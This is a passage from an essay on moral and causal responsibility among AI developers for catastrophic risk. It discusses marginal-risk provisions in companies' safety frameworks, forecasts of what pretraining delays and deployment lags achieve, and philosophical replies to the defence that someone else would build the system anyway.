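Parfit's draft still assumes that an individual's act matters only if it makes, or might make, a difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, rejects that assumption. She describes a Clinton supporter who thinks of her vote as real progress toward a Clinton victory without supposing that it will change the result. If pressed, the supporter may fall back on other reasons, such as her duty as a citizen, but Nefsky thinks her original view of the vote was right.

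On her account, an act can help to bring about an outcome if it could be part of the cause and if, at the time of the act, the outcome might still not happen, at least partly because too few people act that way. Parfit gives the example of a cart that holds water for wounded men in a desert. Adding a pint when the cart is already full only makes it overflow, but adding one when the cart might not fill up helps, even if enough other people later turn out to have added theirs.

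The same account applies to harm. Suppose A, B and C release models with the same flaw in January, March and June, and any one of the models is enough to cause a catastrophe. In January all three might still hold back, so A's release helps to bring the catastrophe about even if B and C would have gone ahead regardless. Whether C's release in June also helps depends on whether A and B can still withdraw their models. If they offer them only through their own servers, they can, and the catastrophe might still be avoided if no company kept a flawed model running. C's release then helps to bring it about. If A and B have let anyone download their models, nobody can recall them, and C's release contributes nothing further, like a pint poured into a cart that is already full.

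Under the NESS test, by contrast, C's model was a cause if all three models were at work when the catastrophe happened, however late C's came. So NESS suits judging a disaster afterward, while Nefsky's account is about what a company had reason to do when it decided.

Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* objects to Nefsky's solution on the ground that, if the outcome will be the same whatever I do, it is hard to see why helping to bring it about should count for or against an act. Any reason to help would also have to vary in strength with the act's likely effect, since otherwise we would have as much reason to help a hopeless cause as one that could go either way. But if the reason does vary in this way, the likely effect may be all that matters. In practice, though, a developer seldom knows that the outcome is settled. A company that would be wrong to treat the catastrophe as certain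 has a reason not to contribute to it, whether helping matters in itself or only through its likely effect.

### A number for each contributor

NESS, Parfit's sets and Nefsky's account of helping all treat contribution as yes or no. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes a scale. It defines an agent's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on this agent alone. An agent that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

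Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five had voted the other way, the count would have been 6–5 and each of the remaining six would have been decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters in the majority is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. If any one of three developers is enough to cause a catastrophe, two must drop out before the third becomes decisive, so k is 2 and each developer's degree is 1/3. In all these cases, k+1 is also the size of Parfit's smallest group.

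These numbers add up to 1 for the three developers, but to 11/6 for the unanimous election and 6 for the close one, so they are not shares of a total. They also don't always fall as more people take part. If it takes two rocks to break a bottle and two children each throw one, each child has a degree of 1. Likewise, if only a race between two developers could cause a catastrophe, each would be fully responsible for it on this measure.

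Chockler and Halpern define an agent's *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility it should expect, given its beliefs before it acts. When developers share a flaw, each one's degree of blame falls as rivals join. If developer A thinks its method has a 30 percent chance of a fatal flaw, its degree of blame is 0.3 when it is the only developer. With three developers it is 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.1, and with ten it is 0.03. This result matches the view that a developer's blame shrinks as the number of participants grows.

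That result is hard to accept as a measure of culpability. Suppose A uses the flawed method alone, and then B and C adopt it independently. A has done nothing new and learned nothing new about the method, but its degree of blame has fallen by two-thirds. A may now be able to achieve less by stopping, which could affect how we judge it, but the reason would then be A's options rather than the number of developers using the method. Parfit's draft makes a similar point about the gunmen, who don't each deserve only half the blame of a single murderer.

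Chockler and Halpern don't claim to measure moral blame. They write that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, both of which moral questions seem to require, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that a voter has a degree of 1 whether he casts the only vote or is one of a hundred who outvote ninety-nine.

The degree of responsibility is more useful for measuring how well a system copes with failures, which is partly what it was meant to do. If each of three components has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for keeping a machine running, the machine will keep running after the loss of any two. Likewise, if each of three developers has a degree of 1/3 for a danger, the danger will remain after any two withdraw. This matters to a regulator because restraining one or even two of the companies will not be enough. The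 danger's persistence is bad for the public, and a degree of 1/3 is not evidence that any of the three has behaved better than a lone developer would have.

### Which developers contribute

A developer should count as contributing to a danger, then, if what it does is a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that is enough to expose people to that danger, whether or not the danger would be as great without the developer. In law, Wright's *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability* similarly treats the fact that a victim would have been no worse off as a limit on liability, not as a denial that the defendant contributed.

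All three developers that use the flawed method contribute to the danger from it. A fourth developer whose models lack the flaw does not, however large it is. It may still contribute to the overall risk by making the others hurry. The careful newcomer whose entry lowers the total risk also contributes, because its own model could still cause the catastrophe.

The judge needs evidence that the developer's own systems could do the damage, or that its conduct made other companies' systems more dangerous. Belonging to a risky industry is not enough. The studies of correlated errors suggest that failures at different companies overlap only partly. If so, each developer adds somewhat to the total risk, and the but-for test is enough to show that contribution. The NESS test is needed only for the danger that the companies' models have in common.

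Contributing in this sense is easy. A developer's chip supplier contributes, and perhaps its electricity supplier does too, just as a carburetor float helped cause Lilly Gray's death. Showing that a developer contributes therefore doesn't show that it deserves any blame, but it does prevent the developer from escaping blame merely by pointing out that its rivals' models would have been enough.

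## Measuring how much one developer adds to the risk

A developer can contribute to a danger and still add very little to it. Several AI companies now ask how much a model would add to the existing risk when they decide how strictly to guard it. This is often sensible, because nobody can say with much confidence how likely a catastrophe is, while a company may have a better idea of whether its new model makes one easier to cause. But the amount a model adds depends on the baseline, and some companies have begun to use their competitors' models as the baseline.

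### The change in Anthropic's policy

Since September 2023 Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. The promise set a standard of *absolute* risk, meaning it concerned how dangerous Anthropic's own models were, whatever other companies did.

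Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, treats catastrophic risk as a collective action problem because the total risk depends on many developers. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. It plans to keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stricter measures are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone.

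Anthropic (2026) also justified the change by saying that it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, that governments had acted slowly, and that some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. For example, the strictest security standard defined by RAND, a research institute, is meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and RAND considers it out of reach at present. A company has good reason not to promise a safeguard it can't build, but that is a poor reason to build the model without it, since the company could choose not to train the model.

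Anthropic's old promise was less firm than it sounded. Williams and Freund point out that a clause added in October 2024 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The original policy had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. They think Anthropic's starting point has changed more than its logic. It used to start from strict future safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

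The current policy defines a *marginal risk analysis* as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Suppose Anthropic concludes that the whole industry is imposing a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly by such an analysis. It must then address four further matters in its Risk Report, a document it publishes every three to six months:

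- how its models' capabilities and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how those comparisons affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or making more capable ones
- what it did to make the public aware of the risk and to encourage regulation

The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

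This last promise is the most useful to an outside judge, because a company that published only its small marginal figure could make a very dangerous industry look tolerable. But the policy sets no level of total risk above which the marginal argument stops being acceptable, and it doesn't define how small an addition has to be. Anthropic could admit that its models are dangerous and that the industry is even more dangerous, and still go ahead. Williams and Freund on balance prefer this openness to a promise that the company would not have kept. They argue that keeping both the pause commitment and the old exception would have given Anthropic an incentive to call its added risk small even when it wasn't. Some of that incentive remains, since a small figure can still help justify going ahead.

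The word "unavoidably" in the definition implies that the danger from rivals is fixed, but some of that danger may exist because Anthropic makes its rivals hurry. None of the four matters requires the company to estimate this effect.

### OpenAI's clause and the other companies

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its safety framework in April 2025. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the central passage. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area of capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and share information to support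 the claim that they are stricter.

OpenAI's 2025 clause had a minimum that Anthropic's marginal risk analysis lacks, because OpenAI must stay stricter than the rival it is responding to. But that minimum drops if the rival weakens its safeguards again, and OpenAI may then weaken its own further. Anthropic's policy has stronger internal checks, including approval by the board and the trust, and requires a fuller account of the reasoning.

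Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit, reviewed such provisions in October 2025. Thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of the frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors. The provisions differed considerably. Amazon asked whether a model gave more help than existing research and tools, which might include other models. Google DeepMind might lower the security around a model if its capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of less secure public models.

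Under Meta's provision, which went furthest, a model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". This applies the but-for test to a product, so if two models could each give a terrorist enough help to build the same weapon, neither is critical.

To rely on a comparison with a competitor, a company has to know what the competitor's model can do, how good the competitor's safeguards are, and whether relaxing its own would raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can know these things reliably. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold that required stronger protections. A company has much less access to a rival's model and can't see some of the rival's safeguards. It also has a financial incentive to conclude that the rival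 is careless, because it could then justify saving money on its own safeguards.

### What to compare the company with

Suppose that before modern AI there was a 1 percent chance of an engineered pandemic in any five-year period. The riskiest model now available, made by company B, raises the chance to 6 percent. Company A then releases a model of similar ability with slightly better safeguards. If A's model were the only one in the world, the chance would be 5 percent. With both models available it is 6.5 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

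A's model adds 4 percentage points of risk compared with the world before modern AI, but only half a point compared with a world that already has B's model. A would be wrong to report that its model adds no risk on the grounds that it is safer than B's, because both models are on the market together.

The additional half point could have several sources. A terrorist may know about A's model but not B's, or may find A's easier to use. The two models may also have different strengths and together give more help than either alone. Williams and colleagues list these as reasons why a second dangerous model can matter even when the first is just as capable. They expect accidents to depend even more on the number of models and users. If one company's model sometimes gives harmful medical advice, a second company that releases a model with the same flaw exposes more patients.

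A third baseline is the world without company A, which requires considering how B would have behaved. Suppose B skipped a month of safety tests because A was close behind, and would otherwise have released a safer model that raised the chance of catastrophe to only 4 percent. Then A added 2.5 points, five times the increase found in the second comparison. But if B copied a safeguard that A had invented, and the chance would have been 8 percent without A, then A lowered the risk by 1.5 points, like the safer entrant considered earlier.

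So the same company, with the same model, can raise the risk by 4 points, half a point or 2.5 points, or even reduce it. All four figures can be accurate because they measure different things. The 4-point figure measures how dangerous the model would be by itself, which matters for deciding whether anyone should be allowed to sell such a model. The half point is how much A's release changes the risk today if B doesn't react. The last two figures compare the world with and without A. Only these match the definition of a developer's marginal contribution to the risk, which includes the developer's effect on rivals.

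A company's conduct as a whole should be compared with the world without that company, but this baseline is also the hardest to estimate. Using the riskiest rival as the baseline is convenient, but it has a perverse effect, since A's model may look better just because B has become more reckless. Other industries seldom accept this kind of comparison. European transport regulation follows the principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, and Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They mention, however, a partial precedent in biosecurity, where people sometimes consider it less risky for a laboratory to study a virus that others already study, though those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

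The world without a company can also mean two things: a world in which the company never existed, or one in which it stops now. The first comparison is for judging its whole history, and the second is for judging whether it should go on. A company that invented an important safeguard five years ago may have made the world safer by existing, but others would keep the safeguard if the company closed tomorrow. Its past benefit wouldn't show that its next model makes anyone safer.

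### Small additions to a rising total

Suppose every company follows a rule that a new model may add at most half a percentage point to the existing risk. Five companies each release four models a year, and each model adds 0.4 points. All twenty releases comply, but the risk rises by 8 points in a year and 24 points in three years, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A company could also comply by splitting a model that would add 2 points into five versions that add 0.4 each.

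Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect and also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safety norm and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's clause offers some protection, because if every company had to stay stricter than the rival it was responding to, none could be the first to relax its safety norms. But a single company outside the rule could start the decline, and the least careful company would then set the standard for all.

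A rule can avoid the ratchet by keeping the baseline fixed, for example by comparing each model with those available in 2023, or by limiting total risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a monthly risk ceiling. Such a ceiling requires somebody to estimate absolute risk, which companies hoped to avoid by measuring marginal risk.

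Critics also object that marginal risk isn't necessarily small. Between three and ten companies build frontier models, depending on how one counts, so one company's share of the risk might be a tenth to a third of the total. If the industry creates a 30 percent chance of catastrophe, that share would be 3 to 10 percentage points. Nobody would let a chemical company take a 3 percent chance of killing millions of people just because its whole industry took a 30 percent chance.

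Dividing the total risk equally among developers is accurate only in some circumstances. If ten developers each independently have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent and each adds about 0.9 points, which is close to a tenth. If each has a 20 percent chance, the total is 89 percent but each adds only 2.7 points, a thirty-third of the total. If the developers share a flaw, each may add nothing. In a race, each may add much more than an equal share. We therefore can't work out how much risk one developer adds from the number of developers.

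But the critics are right that a small fraction of a huge risk can be a large risk. In the example with an 89 percent total, each company's 2.7 points look small mainly because the other nine companies have already made catastrophe so likely. If those nine stopped, the remaining company would add 20 points without changing its own work. A company that reports only the 2.7 points leaves out the 20-point figure, which is the one most needed to judge its conduct.

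### How much Anthropic's November steps change

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) described several steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. These steps offer a rare chance to quantify what one company's restraint achieves.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted it (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic has also stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public until its safety measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

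In the third step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait could grow longer over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls rules of this type deployment lags. AI models do a growing part of AI research, so researchers who have to use an older model make somewhat slower progress, and the next model arrives later.

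Two sets of forecasts estimate the delays. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports results from the AI Futures Project's modelling. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model of *takeoff*, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock's two results are the ones for superintelligence.

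| Restraint | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
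| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The six-week delay accomplishes so little because Anthropic's other research continues during it. On these figures, the company has to delay pretraining for two or three weeks to put off dangerous capabilities by one day, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The waiting period has a similar weakness because, according to Gould and Bostock, research continues during it with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

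The results for the 14-day wait range from two weeks to more than five because they measure the delay to different milestones. Each wait slows work on the next model, which then has its own wait, so the delay accumulates and is longest for superintelligence, the last of the three milestones. The two sets of forecasts roughly agree, but both come from the same group's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also warns of high uncertainty in the figures for the longer wait, which are based on the generous assumption that companies apply it to every small improvement in a model.

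The world reaches a milestone when the first company does. If Anthropic alone waits, it can postpone that date by no more than its lead over the nearest rival, unless its slowness also slows the rival. Suppose Anthropic would have been first by ten days, and its own work now takes 37 days longer. The rival gets there first, and the world reaches the milestone ten days later than it would have. If the rival was going to be first anyway, the date doesn't change. The figures in the table are best read as the effect of all the frontier companies waiting. For Anthropic acting alone, they are closer to an upper limit, especially the longer ones.

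Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may well be true for Anthropic, which could lose much of any lead it has. But because its rivals are so close, the public gains little time. A large sacrifice by one company can therefore have a small effect on the total risk. Whether the company deserves credit for it is a separate question.

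Slowing the leader might also slow the companies that learn from it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that if American companies slowed down, China would too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal. The argument is weaker when only one American company slows down, because Chinese companies can copy the others.

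These delays are short compared with those in other proposals. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock point out that the waiting periods he now proposes would gain less time than that. A 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year. Larsen and Dean (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026) roughly estimate that limiting research on new capabilities to 15 percent of AI companies' computing power, starting in January 2027, would gain a year. They think even a year is probably not enough to prevent AI systems from taking over.

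The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Anthropic is offering to slow to 85, when the driver needs to stop. Lifland views the 14-day wait more favorably, calling its effect "non-negligible", and thinks it is useful for a company to practice this kind of restraint before it needs more of it.

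### Why delay is not the same as lower risk

A delay makes people safer only if something useful happens in the meantime. Suppose models at today's level carry a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each month, and a delay keeps the world at this level for two extra months. This adds 0.4 percentage points of risk. If two months of safety research would cut the danger from the next generation of models by 3 points, the delay is well worth it. If the research achieves nothing, the delay slightly increases the total risk, at least over any period long enough for the next generation to arrive.

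In Gan's model, a company that takes computing power away from capability research gives safety research more time before each new capability arrives, but the world also spends longer exposed at each level. If the company instead moves computing power from its customers to safety research, capabilities arrive on the original dates. In Gan's main scenario, doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, but they show how a company could greatly reduce the risk without delaying new capabilities.

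A company could also delay a dangerous model by six weeks, learn nothing, and release it unchanged. So the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't measure how much safer Anthropic's pretraining delay makes the world. If the company uses the time to prevent the theft of a dangerous model, the benefit could be far larger than that of a two- or three-day postponement. If a less careful rival takes the lead in the meantime, the total risk could even rise. To judge the six-week delay, we need to know what Anthropic fixed during it and what its rivals did, neither of which the forecasts were designed to cover.

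### Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk

Amodei writes that by operating carefully, Anthropic "could reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world in which it didn't exist. This is a much larger claim than that its models add little to the risk. He words it cautiously and presents it as the theory on which he and others founded the company, but he also believes that Anthropic's record has borne out the overall strategy.

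Amodei describes several ways this might happen. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its detailed accounts of risk can help the public oversee the industry. Responsible practices also attract talented people. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He reports that once a few candidates have mentioned a practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

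He also admits to a "real tension". Anthropic has more influence on its rivals if it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Its total effect on risk is therefore the danger from its own models, plus the danger it adds by making rivals hurry, minus the danger it removes by making them more careful.

Suppose the other developers would create a 25 percent risk if Anthropic had never existed, and Anthropic's own models carry an independent 5 percent risk. For the total to stay at 25 percent, as the claim requires, Anthropic's good influence must lower the others' risk by about 4 points, to about 21 percent. If competition from Anthropic would by itself have pushed the others' risk up to 30 percent, its good influence must lower that risk by about 9 points. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has published measurements that could replace them.

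There is reasonable evidence that Anthropic influences what its rivals publish. The company noted in its February announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies use similar filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic adopted the first. They add that the frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

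This evidence is limited because rivals might have written frameworks anyway as governments and the public grew more worried, and because a framework can leave a company's models no safer than before. Influence can also do harm, and Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If Anthropic gets credit for the frameworks that rivals copied, it should also get some of the blame if they follow it in weakening their commitments.

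There is even less evidence on acceleration. Amodei gives no estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up the field, and his claim can't be assessed without one. He runs the company, and the claim is the main justification for its existence, so his belief in it shouldn't count for much without outside support. His admission that leading accelerates the field is more credible, because he has little to gain from it.

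A company can also bias its answer by making inconsistent assumptions about its rivals. It may treat their behavior as fixed when it estimates the danger it adds, which makes their risks seem unavoidable, but assume they respond readily to its example when it estimates the good it does. Both estimates need the same assumption. If competitors watch Anthropic closely enough to copy its safeguards, they probably also watch it closely enough to hurry when it releases a better model.

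Rivals' internal records would be the best evidence. They could show whether a rival shortened its safety tests after an Anthropic release, or adopted a safeguard because Anthropic had shown it worked. Independent tests could establish whether the rival's models then behaved better.

The steps of November 2026 could provide some evidence of this kind. If OpenAI and Google spend longer on safety work while Anthropic holds back its models, Amodei's account of Anthropic's influence becomes more plausible. If they speed up to win Anthropic's customers, restraint by one company has achieved less than he hoped. The test would be imperfect because the companies also respond to the same news and governments.

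Even complete records would only show how rivals reacted to Anthropic. Comparing this with a world in which Anthropic never existed also requires guessing where its researchers, investors and computer chips would have gone. If most would have gone to OpenAI or Google, the race might have been almost as fast without Anthropic, with fewer companies in it.

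## Testing the defence that someone else would build it anyway

If Anthropic's researchers, investors and chips would otherwise have gone to OpenAI and Google, Anthropic could argue that the race would have been about as dangerous without it. Other developers could argue the same about themselves. This is the replacement defence, which turns an estimate of how much a developer adds to the risk into an excuse:

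1. If we did not build this system, someone else would.
2. The public would then face at least as much risk as it does now.
3. Nobody deserves blame for an act that leaves people no worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. We therefore deserve no blame for building it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. The first two premises are predictions about rivals. The third is a moral claim, and even people who could easily use it to excuse themselves may not believe it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid huge losses at the energy company Enron, went to prison for his part in the fraud. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2019) quotes him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

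### What a developer would have to prove

The simplest version of the defence is that the same thing would happen without the company. A company that says this has to show that a rival would build a system at least as dangerous at about the same time. The timing matters because if the rival would have needed another year, the public has lost a year in which researchers might have found better safeguards.

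The company also has to show that somebody would really take its place. When an employee resigns, the employer usually hires a replacement. But nobody appoints a successor to a developer that leaves the race, and its rivals may take over only some of its work. (Shell made a similar claim about oil in a Dutch court, arguing that other sellers would fill the gap.)

Others say that something worse would happen without them. In October 2016, members of the British parliament wanted to suspend arms sales to Saudi Arabia after allegations of war crimes in Yemen. Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, replied that other Western countries would happily supply the weapons with far fewer scruples. A developer making this argument has to show that its replacement would be more dangerous, and that its presence doesn't make its rivals more dangerous. The defence also holds only as long as the developer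 is more careful than whoever would replace it.

A developer may say instead that it would stop if the others did. This implies that it thinks the work is too dangerous, since it would otherwise have little reason to want everyone to stop. To defend carrying on, it has to show that stopping alone would do no good and that it would keep its word if the others agreed. The promise is easy to make while nobody expects them to agree. It is more credible if the developer says which rivals would have to stop and how anyone could check that they had, and then works towards such an agreement.

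It is easy to confuse the claim that the same thing would happen anyway with the claim that something worse would. Evidence that a rival will soon release a similar model supports only the first claim.

### If only consequences count

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that the same argument would excuse working as a contract killer or supervising a gas chamber, since someone else is always willing to do it. Most people don't take the argument seriously in those cases. But it is hard to say what is wrong with it if you think, as Glover did, that we should judge acts by their consequences.

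Glover accepted that the argument sometimes succeeds, but thought it does so much less often than people suppose, partly because they treat small effects as nothing. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The bandits then have moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, though the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor does a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small to notice.

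Haste in a race probably works this way. Nobody could detect the effect of one product launch on a rival's testing schedule, but if a hundred launches together cut two months from everyone's testing, each launch contributed to that loss.

People also fall for what Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, calls a "size illusion". A donation won't end a famine, but it may save someone's life, and that life matters no less because the famine is large. Likewise, if by stopping a developer could take half a percentage point off the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, it would save 500,000 lives on average. So a consequentialist can't excuse the developer for adding only a little risk unless that risk is close to zero or the benefits outweigh it.

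Glover's other reply was that the choice has side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can look for more useful work, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and Glover doubted that anyone could keep such dishonesty out of the rest of their life. Small acts can also feed what Glover called spirals, as when a party that loses votes looks less likely to win and so loses more.

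But side effects don't always count against taking the job. Glover imagined a scientist with little influence, a large family and almost no chance of other work, and thought the side effects might favor accepting in that case. He added that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously, but that most people's refusals don't attract that kind of interest.

In this respect a leading AI developer is much more like Russell than the obscure scientist. Its rivals study every release, governments ask its advice, and newspapers around the world would report its withdrawal. One more engineer at the company may make no difference, but it doesn't follow that the company makes none.

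### George and the keener chemist

Two years before Glover's paper, Bernard Williams (1973) described a similar case in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's job is putting the family under strain. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the post will go to a man who has no such scruples and would push the research along faster. The older chemist is making the offer partly to keep this man out.

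George can therefore use the strongest version of the replacement defence, that something worse would happen without him. Williams thought utilitarians would say that George should obviously take the job, though many people would doubt that he should. He explained this doubt by arguing that utilitarians leave out the idea that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does". If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for research he could have stopped the keener man from doing as for research he does himself. Williams thought this view cuts people off from the commitments that make their actions their own, which he described as a loss of integrity.

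Williams made the point more sharply with a second example. A captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, will shoot the other one himself. If Jim refuses, the captain's soldier will kill all twenty. Williams allowed that killing one prisoner might be the right answer, though he denied that this was obvious. But he insisted that Jim would not *make* the soldier shoot by refusing. If the captain told Jim that his refusal had left him no alternative, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase".

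That remark applies to AI developers in two ways. If a careful company withdraws and a reckless one takes its customers, the reckless company is still the one that acted recklessly. And a company that says its rivals left it no choice has usually made a choice, even if slowing down might have meant heavy losses.

Glover wasn't persuaded. He thought people who refuse to do the harm themselves, whatever the consequences, may be putting a clear conscience ahead of other people's welfare. He also thought we confuse judgements of acts with judgements of people. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to shoot, we might admire the trait that stopped him and still think he had made the wrong decision.

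Glover's distinction matters for culpability, and it limits what we can conclude from Williams's argument. Integrity gives George a reason to refuse the job, but it gives the rest of us little reason to blame him if he reluctantly accepts it to support his family and keep out someone worse. Integrity also hardly applies to a developer that never had scruples about building AI. To blame that developer, we need a reason that concerns the people it puts at risk.

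### Joint wrongs and unconsented risks

Christopher Kutz, a philosopher of law, gave a different reply in his book *Complicity* (2000). He held that people who intentionally take part in a group's action are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that the absence of any one crew would not have spared the city, but each airman meant to do his part in the raid.

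Kutz's view works well inside a single developer, where an engineer who helps to build a dangerous model can't escape blame by pointing out that the company would have hired someone else. The view works less well between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are competing and have no joint plan to endanger anyone, so each may intend to win the race without intending to take part in a shared wrong.

Some critics of Anthropic rely instead on a rule against imposing grave risks on others. If several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not murder him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to work. One defender of the company replied that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient. A critic answered that the surgeon needs the patient's consent.

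Consent does seem to be the important difference, though surgeons may operate without it in an emergency, when the patient is unconscious and the operation improves the chance of survival. A developer, however, could seek the public's consent through governments. Nuclear weapons give the defender a stronger example. Few people think a country must give up its weapons while its enemies keep theirs, even though keeping them exposes millions of foreigners to a terrible risk.

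Both examples suggest that a rule against imposing grave risk can have exceptions, and the surgeon example helps to show what they are. The surgeon may have an excuse for operating if the operation improves the patient's chances, but not for operating and collecting the fee if it leaves those chances exactly as they were. Similarly, a developer does not justify imposing a danger on the public by showing only that the public would have faced the same danger anyway. It needs to show that people are safer because it takes part. A strict consequentialist would disagree, since on that view an act that changes nothing is not wrong.

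### A defence from inside Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published an essay about leaving the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. The essay is an unusually frank use of the replacement defence, because Carlsmith concedes most of what critics say about the danger. He thinks the technology Anthropic is building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that no one, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

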